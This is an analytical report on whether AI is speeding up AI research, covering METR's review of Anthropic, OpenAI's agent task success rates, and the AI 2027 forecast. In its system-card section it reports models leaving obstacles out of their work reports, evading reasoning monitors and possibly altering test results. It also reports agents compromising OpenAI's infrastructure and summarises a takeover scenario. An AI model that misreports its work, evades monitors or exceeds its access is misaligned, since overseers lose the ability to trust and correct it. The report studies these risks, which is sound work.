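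Staff told METR that AI mostly helps people with their research and seldom makes important contributions by itself. One researcher said people had found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which worked. Anthropic also estimates that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the estimate is not independent, and leading a supervised task is still far from choosing what the company should study. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI progress, extrapolates from these figures and expects Claude to lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. His forecast assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than the first 26% were.

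METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, of computing power for training or experiments, or of better algorithms left to find. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident that it found them all.

### The part due to AI

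An acceleration of 1.9 times means that progress is 0.9 above the old pace. If AI causes 80% of that increase, its contribution is 0.72, and AI alone would have raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

times the old one. This is the AI-attributable acceleration, about 1.7-fold. Dividing the increase in proportion instead, so that the contributions multiply rather than add, gives 1.9^0.8, or 1.67, which is almost the same. (The 1.7 that Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5 is a different quantity, the whole acceleration with fewer models in the data.)

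The 1.9 figure is the better guide to how fast Anthropic is moving now. The 1.7 matters for predicting future progress, because it is the part that could grow as the models improve. Each better model can do more of the work on its successor, whereas a hiring spree may not happen again.

The 1.7 figure is only approximate. If we keep the 80% and use the ends of the confidence interval, the AI-attributable acceleration ranges from 1.4 to 2.4. The 80% is also a guess, which METR calls substantially uncertain. With 60% and an overall acceleration of 1.9, the AI-attributable acceleration would be about 1.5. METR had pointed out in July that an estimate like this requires separating AI's contribution from those of human researchers and training compute. It added that a rise in capabilities is always a late sign of faster research, because nobody can measure a model until it exists.

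### How much faster do employees work?

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, in which the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, users of the best internal model reported producing about 12 times as much, roughly double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

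METR treats the October answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, and people gave them little thought. METR had made a similar complaint in May about the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the company's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR objected to the sample size and question wording, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

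Even an accurate answer wouldn't show how fast the company is progressing. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt interprets a fourfold gain as staff doing the equivalent of four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. He estimates that progress would be only about 1.75 times as fast, since staff would still have to wait for experiments to run.

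If the same relation holds at other speeds, progress rises roughly as the 0.4 power of staff speed, because 4^0.4 is about 1.74. The 12-fold gain from the October polls would then imply progress about 2.7 times as fast, which is well above METR's best guess, though METR does not rule it out. A 1.7-fold acceleration would require staff to be nearly four times as fast at everything they do. In March, Greenblatt considered his fourfold figure extreme, and he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. After METR's study, he said he had been seriously wrong.

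In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code a day as before, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In a July note, METR worked out what could produce such an increase. AI might have made coding at least 23 times faster, with most of the extra code being of little value because other work was holding researchers back. Or it might have made coding only moderately faster, with every extra line still worth having. If both the speed-up and the value of extra code were large, engineers would have written even more than eight times as much. METR judged that researchers were plausibly more than twice as productive overall. Under Greenblatt's relation, doubling staff speed would raise the pace of progress by only about a third.

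### A steeper line or a single jump?

The index is the main public evidence for METR's conclusion, and its result depends on debatable choices. When METR varied the statistical method, the benchmarks and the set of models, it got accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9, though most were close to two. The published interval of 1.5 to 2.8 therefore understates the uncertainty.

Toby Ord, whose formula for time horizons appeared earlier, has the most specific objection. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, which can produce a one-off jump in capability. Allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 19 last year, with 5 of those points coming from the larger run. It would then rise by only 14 points next year, unless Anthropic made another jump of the same size.

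METR found that the growth of training compute hadn't accelerated, but this doesn't fully answer Ord, because computing power can grow steadily on average and still reach the models in a few large steps. More data should eventually settle the matter, since scores would go back to rising at the old rate after a one-off jump but would keep rising faster if there were a true acceleration.

METR also gets 1.4 when it includes models from every developer. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent gains look larger, or Anthropic may have tuned its models to benchmarks less than its rivals did. The second explanation would make Anthropic's trend the better guide to real progress. The best score on Epoch's index has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024, which supports a more modest acceleration across the industry. If Anthropic was partly catching up, the date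 when *anyone* builds superintelligence should move less than the date when Anthropic does.

METR acknowledges that progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. For example, a company that improved by 8 points a year during a slow period and by 16 points a year afterwards has doubled its pace. But if its normal pace was 11 points a year, it is now improving less than 1.5 times as fast as normal.

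There is some independent support for a large acceleration. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but became convinced of it. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris points out that the index was the main part of the analysis that Anthropic allowed METR to publish, but not METR's main reason for its conclusion. Objections to the index therefore weaken the public case for that conclusion more than they weaken METR's own case for it.

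In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson lists several other possible explanations, including saturated benchmarks and developers training for the tests. He thinks a bigger difficulty is that the gains may be mostly in mathematics and coding, where results are easy to verify. If skill in those fields doesn't transfer to other work, even rapidly accelerating progress there would have limited near-term effects on society.

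METR shares part of this worry. Its index is based on tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and METR doesn't know how far the acceleration extends to messier work. That uncertainty is a large problem for forecasts of superintelligence but a smaller one for forecasts of recursive self-improvement, because much AI research consists of code and experiments with measurable results, although somebody still has to choose the experiments.

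Benchmarks can also make progress look too slow. METR notes that Anthropic's scores in mathematics haven't accelerated much, although AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. It also saw signs that some growth rates had increased further in recent months, which an average over the whole year would hide.

### Is it paid for or self-sustaining?

Some economists and technologists accept that progress has sped up but doubt that AI is speeding up its own development. David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, writing in a personal capacity, raised such doubts about METR's study. One objection Ball reports is that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. Alex Imas and Luis Garicano likewise argue that rising inputs explain much of the acceleration.

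If a company's total research doubles every year and its software efficiency doubles with it, *r* is 1. If the company then raises enough money to quadruple its research every year, efficiency doubles every six months, even though AI is no better than before at turning research into progress. The pace slows again if the money stops growing so fast.

Running Claude as a research assistant also costs money. AI could therefore be doing most of the extra research, as METR's 80% figure implies, even if the sceptics are right that the amount of research still depends on how much the company can spend. METR and the sceptics would still disagree about whether the acceleration could continue if spending levelled off.

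Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue pays for more computing power. This could create a loop, because companies can use that computing power to train better models, which attract more customers. By his figures, the revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covers. This loop is slower than one that runs entirely in software, because it requires building data centres, and it depends on customers and investors continuing to pay.

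METR's evidence on training compute narrows the argument but doesn't settle it, because a company can also spend more on experiments and on running AI agents. METR says it had expected no great acceleration, because ideas get harder to find and AI has relied so heavily on growing computing power. A doubling would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. AI labour could be that input, but an outsider couldn't tell how much of it comes from better models and how much from bigger budgets without Anthropic's records of both.

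### The missing evidence

METR saw some of those records, but the public can't see them. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the detailed analysis of bottlenecks.

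Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

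This is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but it means readers can't test the most important steps. They can examine the index and repeat the arithmetic from 1.9 to 1.7, but they can't see how METR arrived at 80% or why it found no bottleneck. METR says that people have to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. It also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have produced agreement.

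METR's judgment is more credible than Anthropic's own because METR is independent and, according to the news agency AP, funded by donations. But Anthropic invited METR in, decided which records were too sensitive to share, and was preparing to sell stock to the public. News of rapid progress might attract investors, although news that the company was approaching its own danger threshold might worry them. A second team with the same access could show whether METR's conclusion depends on who reviews the evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

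### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens within its AI development and to have made its models much harder to steal.

Anthropic's estimates have moved closer to the twofold threshold during 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, it put the speed-up "well short of" twofold. In August, it wrote in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated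 an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private report.

No method in this field can distinguish 1.97 from 2. The phrase "less than two" was accurate about the central estimate but misleading about how close the company might be to two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report understated the acceleration overall.

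Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by October depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused. The threshold counts only progress attributable to AI, which we estimated at 1.7. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, the total has to reach 2.25 for AI's part to reach two. That is above METR's best guess but within its range. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read both the study and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had probably already crossed the threshold.

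A few days before the study appeared, Anthropic told prospective investors in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration. According to Rodriguez, a later filing said that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expected from its next models. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications but had not said what it would do.

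The threshold matters for the loss-of-control scenario because faster progress leaves less time to check each model before it helps to build the next. At twice the old pace, a three-month safety review spans what used to be six months of progress. The study measured how fast capabilities were growing, not whether the models would tend to resist correction. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, by which time Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models.

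## How AI agents perform on OpenAI's own research tasks

METR based its conclusion about Anthropic largely on records that the public can't see. OpenAI has published more about its own research, including how often AI agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, gave success rates from January to July. A second *Research acceleration* report, published on 18 November, extended the figures to October.

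These figures help to show whether the abilities behind METR's time horizons carry over to real AI research. The tasks were work that researchers needed done, not tests chosen because a program could score them or because earlier models had failed them.

### How OpenAI judged success

The data come from sessions in which people in OpenAI's research organisation used coding agents, such as the company's own Codex. OpenAI calls them all researchers, although some build infrastructure or manage projects. In September, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify each task as a success or a failure, and grouped the tasks by estimates of how long they would have taken a person.

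OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably makes the agents look better than they are, because the results that are hardest to judge tend to come from the vaguest tasks, where models do worse.

In the September report, a task could count as successful even if a person had helped. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The main figures in the November report count only tasks that agents completed on their own. OpenAI had also changed its method by then, so the figures from the two reports don't form a single series.

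In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet in October, agents working alone still failed at about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The announcement and the October result can both be true because OpenAI's definition allows for human help.

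### From 23% to 46%

OpenAI estimates that unaided success rates at least doubled in seven months.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates varied much more by kind of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives two rates from the November report besides the three OpenAI highlighted.

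| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

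How easily a result can be checked doesn't fully explain which research tasks AI can do. Agents did badly at writing code that runs finished models, even though a computer can check whether such code works and how fast it is, so AI seems like it should improve quickly at this task. They had a much higher success rate at communication, which is harder to grade. The reason isn't obvious. Perhaps a passable summary is easier to produce than code that fits into a large existing system, or the classifier was more lenient with prose.

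The 46% also covers only the tasks that researchers handed to agents, and excludes those they kept for themselves. If researchers delegated half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would be completing only 23% of all such tasks.

An agent that usually fails can still be worth using. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result would take her 20 minutes. If the agent has a 46% chance of success, she spends those 20 minutes to avoid an average of 83 minutes of work. If checking the result took an hour and a half, she would be better off doing the task herself. In practice, some work that agents appear to have finished contains mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

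OpenAI's researchers evidently find it worthwhile to delegate work to agents. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used about $600 worth of agent work a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day in October. By then, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, so others could make progress while one failed.

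### What researchers choose to delegate

According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. People learn what agents do well and give them more of that work. Suppose agents did only two kinds of work, and succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of the coding tasks at the bottom of the table. If monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of their tasks, their overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the models.

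There are signs that something like this happened. OpenAI found that between January and August agents produced notably more text for technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in November. But the amount of text doesn't show how many tasks they attempted, so we can't calculate the effect and subtract it.

The mix probably can't account for the whole rise. March's 23% was below even the lowest rate in the November breakdown, so no combination of those later rates could produce it. (This is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the breakdown isn't limited to tasks of two to four hours.)

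Success rates can also hide progress. As models improve, researchers trust them with harder tasks, so a better model may succeed no more often than its predecessor did. OpenAI saw researchers delegate more high-level tasks to models during 2026.

OpenAI could separate these effects by giving its March and October models the same sample of real requests, as METR does with its own tasks.

### Who has the ideas

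OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents can do as much as 100 people without them, each person gets about 1.7 times as much done. Research would then advance only about 1.2 times as fast, according to the relation between staff speed and progress that we took from Ryan Greenblatt's estimate. But the trade was hypothetical, and people are bad at answering hypothetical questions like this.

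Who came up with the ideas may matter more than the hours saved. The pre-training researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, told OpenAI that people came up with all the core ideas they identified behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about ten weeks later, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. According to Infobae, one researcher credited Codex with key insights, while another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who work on later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

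These are only a few recollections, and it is hard to say afterwards who contributed what to a conversation. Still, they suggest that AI was beginning to contribute ideas in at least one area of research. Some researchers complained that agents lacked "research taste" and produced "AI slop" that people had to check closely. One researcher thought he was still better than the agents at choosing ideas, but had no confidence that this would last.

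### Sixteen minutes of real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data to quantify his objection to benchmark-based charts. He estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. His estimate for Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, is about nine minutes. Estimates derived from benchmarks are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer.

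The nine-hour and six-hour figures are extrapolations, not METR measurements. They are based on a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which roughly held among the models METR had tested. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, about 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 21 times his figure for Google. Newer models may well have longer horizons, but some of the 33-fold gap could come from errors in the extrapolation.

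The 16-minute figure also includes an upward adjustment that Naam made for ambiguous or impossible requests and for failures in the agents' tools. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to such problems. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve as steep as the one for Mythos Preview, that cuts the 80% horizon by more than half. If 15% are impossible, the horizon shrinks to about a fifth of its length, and if more than 20% are, no agent can have an 80% horizon.

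Human experts might not reach 80% by this standard either. In a METR study from March 2026, described in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected by real developers*, four developers reviewed code for software projects they maintain. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written it. They approved only 68% of the human solutions, all of which the projects had already accepted. Comparing agents with people at OpenAI would require the human success rate on the same requests.

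### What could produce a 33-fold gap

One difference is whose working time is measured. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, this difference alone could reduce the 33-fold gap to between two and seven times. But OpenAI describes the estimates only as the time a human would take, which could also mean a newcomer.

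A second difference is who judges the work. The developers in METR's March study also reviewed AI solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, and would have rejected about half of those that had passed the automatic tests. They often objected to the style, but in many cases the code didn't fix the problem. Even after METR adjusted the results for the human solutions that the developers had rejected, the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from about 50 minutes with automatic grading to about 8 minutes with the developers' reviews.

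Multiplying this sixfold difference by a tenfold difference in speed gives 60, more than enough to explain the gap. But the two differences may overlap, and the study covered only three software projects, so the calculation shows only that differences researchers already knew about could be large enough. Naam notes that METR and the forecasters whose predictions he criticises had expected some gap between benchmarks and real work.

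Naam has nevertheless shown that a nine-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can reliably do work that takes a specialist a day. For forecasts of superintelligence, it matters more whether the gap between benchmark estimates and real work is constant. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, AI reaches any given horizon on real work 18 months after it does on the benchmark. If they double every seven months, the delay is almost three years. But if the gap keeps growing, progress on real work is slower, and the delay gets longer every year.

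### Is the gap growing?

Naam calculates that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from benchmark trends.

We can check this roughly by fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks. If the typical task in each group is near the middle of the group's range on a logarithmic scale, typical tasks take about 2.8 hours in one group and 5.7 hours in the other.

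| Horizon fitted to OpenAI's rates | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure for 80% success matches Naam's, but this is partly luck, since he adjusted OpenAI's rates and we didn't. The difference between the rows is more informative. Agents improved almost as fast as METR's recent trend at 50% success but barely improved at 80%, which supports Naam. If both trends continued, agents would complete tasks that take people a working month with 50% success in 2029, but not with 80% success until about 2041.

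Neither date deserves much confidence. The 80% horizons are far shorter than any of the tasks we used to calculate them, so small errors in the measured success rates would change them a lot. Growth at 80% was also slow because success fell less steeply with task length in October than in March. This could happen if agents had become good at some long tasks, such as monitoring training runs, but still failed at many short ones. Companies would then see a lot of progress if they could choose which tasks to delegate, but little if they wanted an agent to do any task reliably.

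June to October was also an unusual period at OpenAI. On 20 July, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a training system, then restored it with significant restrictions. From 7 August, researchers could use its Astra model only in higher-security environments. These changes may have made some tasks harder for agents or prevented researchers from using the best model on them. Google published figures for only one period, so we can't tell from them whether its gap is growing.

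METR's March study offers some independent support for Naam. Scores rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly when developers judged the code than when a program did, although METR considers this result statistically weaker than its finding of a gap between the two sets of scores. So there is good evidence that benchmarks overstate what agents can do at work, but only weak evidence that the gap is growing.

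### Developers outside the AI companies

Research at OpenAI may differ from ordinary software work, since its staff get the newest models early and know how to use them. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task that experienced open-source developers worked on, and found that the models of early 2025 slowed them down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up suggesting that more recent models speed developers up substantially, though people still cite the 2025 trial as evidence that AI doesn't help programmers.

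METR no longer trusts this method to measure the size of the speed-up. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. The trial lost many of the tasks where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggest. At OpenAI, the choice of tasks may have the opposite effect, because the data include only tasks that researchers thought worth giving to an agent.

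Many developers also now run several agents at once. A programmer who runs four agents on four two-hour problems may finish them all in one afternoon, so time per task is a poor measure of how much she got done. METR has begun to look for other methods, including automatic analysis of agents' records.

### A modest rise on OpenAI's index

If agents were greatly speeding up research at OpenAI, its models should be improving faster. The company tracks this with its own version of the ECI, which includes some of its internal tests. Since August 2025 the score has risen by 16.4 points a year, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch measured for the best models since late 2024.

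That would be only 17% faster, and the difference may not be real. The two indexes combine different benchmarks and cover different periods, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models score higher on its own version than on the original, according to the iXBT article. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi adds that the index has few data points and gives OpenAI's two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, nearly the same score, although they differed substantially on several other tests.

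In the five months to October, the time agents spent working for each researcher rose elevenfold. There are good reasons to expect a smaller rise in the pace of progress. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time and slow down the rest. For example, if agents did half of the work eleven times as fast and people did the other half at the old speed, the work overall would go only 1.8 times as fast. Models released in October also depend heavily on research done months earlier, when agents did less. The index therefore doesn't rule out a large acceleration at OpenAI, but it provides much less evidence for one than METR found at Anthropic.

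### GPT-6.2 Astra's safety rating

OpenAI also rates how much each new model could contribute to AI research. It classified GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with the models on 17 November. Astra was the first model with this rating that OpenAI released to the public. GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach the threshold.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework defined the "High" level as helping researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, "Critical", required fully automated AI research. In an internal poll that closely matched the definition of "High", 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer together with a model from 2024.

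thezvi lists the five tests in the assessment. Models had to:

- find out why real OpenAI experiments had failed
- write faster calculation programs for an OpenAI chip
- shorten the training of a small language model
- improve an existing model within a fixed budget
- build models for machine learning competitions

All five tests have definite goals, and none requires the model to decide what is worth studying. thezvi doesn't think the tests give a great picture by themselves, but thinks they are good enough when combined with experience using the model inside the company.

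The system card also contains evidence about how the models tend to behave, which the capability rating doesn't cover. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. OpenAI warns that a model could alter test results or mislead researchers about experiments, and that this could look like ordinary work and make later models less safe. Altered results or incomplete reports could also inflate success rates by making failures look like successes.

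## The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

The AI Futures Project uses measurements like METR's and OpenAI's to forecast dates, and it publishes each revision with its reasons. Its record shows in unusual detail how evidence about current abilities changes a forecast. Between April 2025 and November 2026, its members' central estimates moved about two years later and then returned to roughly where they started.

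### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how an invented American company, OpenBrain, might build superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander is the blogger who replied to Steven Pinker. In the story, the AI agents of 2025 are impressive but unreliable. They speed up coding in early 2026, and in mid-2026 the Chinese government pools the country's AI projects to catch up. During 2027, AI takes over OpenBrain's coding and then its research. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year and becomes superintelligent by early 2028.

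The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain races ahead with AI that it can't trust, and the AI takes control and kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and makes its AI trustworthy, which leaves a few dozen executives and officials with enormous power. Both endings start from the same AI, so even if we knew the dates exactly, we wouldn't know whether people would keep control.

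Many readers took the title as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. In November 2025, the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 48% later or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. Kokotajlo's median had already slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing, and Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". By that reading, there was about an 80% chance that things would go more slowly.

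Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, told the podcast AXRP in *50* (2026) that the team wrote a story because they knew of no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through. A story with dates and numbers is also easier to check than a general warning.

### From an anchor to superintelligence

The group's forecasts come from a simulation, the AI Futures Model, whose results each author then adjusts by judgment. The first stage predicts the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. To make this prediction, the group needs an anchor, something it can measure now and extrapolate, and a threshold on the same scale.

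They began with METR's time horizon and in August 2026 added two more anchors. One is revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To use it, they have to guess how much a company would be earning when it automated coding. The other anchor, which they prefer, is the coding speed-up that AI gives engineers. If *u* is today's speed-up, *U* is the speed-up at the Automated Coder and the part above 1 doubles every *d* months, the wait is

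*d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)).

Lifland and colleagues give Kokotajlo's central estimates as a present speed-up of 2, a threshold of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The part of the speed-up above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings. That takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time shows which matter most.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated Coder arrives |
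|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Threshold of 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |
| Present speed-up of 1.2 instead of 2 | May 2029 |
| Present speed-up of 4 instead of 2 | September 2027 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |
| Doubling every 10 months instead of 5 | March 2030 |

All of these alternatives are plausible, except perhaps the last. The full model uses a threshold of 32. A speed-up of 1.2 is the top of the range in METR's follow-up trial with developers, a result METR considers too low. The speed-up of 4 is the average from an April survey of Anthropic's staff. The doubling time of 3.5 months comes from the same kind of survey, and Kokotajlo lengthened it to five months partly because researchers he respects thought growth was slower. The dates range from 2027 to 2030, mostly because of uncertainty about growth.

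Kokotajlo found it striking that all three anchors gave him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident as a result. This is weaker support than it sounds, because he chose the estimates for all three. The authors concede that they may have unconsciously picked values that fitted their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. (Lifland did see the results of the simple version before choosing his.)

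The second stage is a feedback loop. AI and human programmers supply coding labour, which lets a company run more experiments on its computers. How much it learns from them depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments worth running. The findings make the next AI more capable, so it supplies more coding labour and has better research taste. The simulation continues past the Superhuman AI Researcher to "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which at least matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then to superintelligence.

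The last stage has the least evidence behind it, since no company has had such researchers. In early 2026 Kokotajlo expected about a year between full coding automation and superintelligence, and Lifland expected about two. In August the authors corrected their forecast, which had left out the time a company needs to train a new model before it benefits from a better training method. The correction made very fast progress less likely.

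### Marking the scenario's first year

*AI 2027* included numerical predictions, which allowed Lifland and Kokotajlo to grade their own forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that progress on the quantities they could measure was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. A July note raised the estimate to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, an event set *t* months after April 2025 would happen *t*/0.65 months after April 2025. The scenario goes from coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, or months 21 to 33. At the 65% pace, that stretch would run from December 2027 to the middle of 2029, or months 32 to 51. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so they estimated that at the 65%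 pace it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

But individual predictions varied widely around that average. The scenario predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Faulty test problems may explain some of the gap, since OpenAI later audited the benchmark and found enough of them to limit even a perfect programmer to 84%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecast's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained a mistake. Progress on this measure could therefore be judged about on schedule or a third slower than forecast, depending on which comparison is used.

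The lowest score was for AI's speed-up of software research, the quantity that matters most to the feedback loop. Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, this speed-up was only 17% of what the scenario had implied, and that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data centres. The authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began, so their figure for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original figure for its start. Part of the shortfall therefore came from correcting the starting point, without good measurements at either date.

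The political predictions did worse. By August 2026 the authors saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds the same pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Its technical forecasts mostly held up, including the change from chatbots to agents, but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. This matters for AI 2027's loss-of-control endings, which depend heavily on what companies and governments decide.

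### Two years later, then back again

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028, for a rapid feedback-driven rise | 2030, for a superhuman coder |
| January 2026 | late 2029, for the Automated Coder | early 2032, for the Automated Coder |
| April 2026 | mid-2028, for the Automated Coder | mid-2030, for the Automated Coder |
| August 2026 | November 2027, for the Automated Coder | January 2030, for the Automated Coder |
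| November 2026 | 2027, for the Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, for the Superhuman AI Researcher |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because both the milestones and the conditions changed. The superhuman coder milestone is slightly more demanding than the Automated Coder milestone. Until August, some authors were predicting what would actually happen, while others were predicting what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. They now all make the second kind of prediction.

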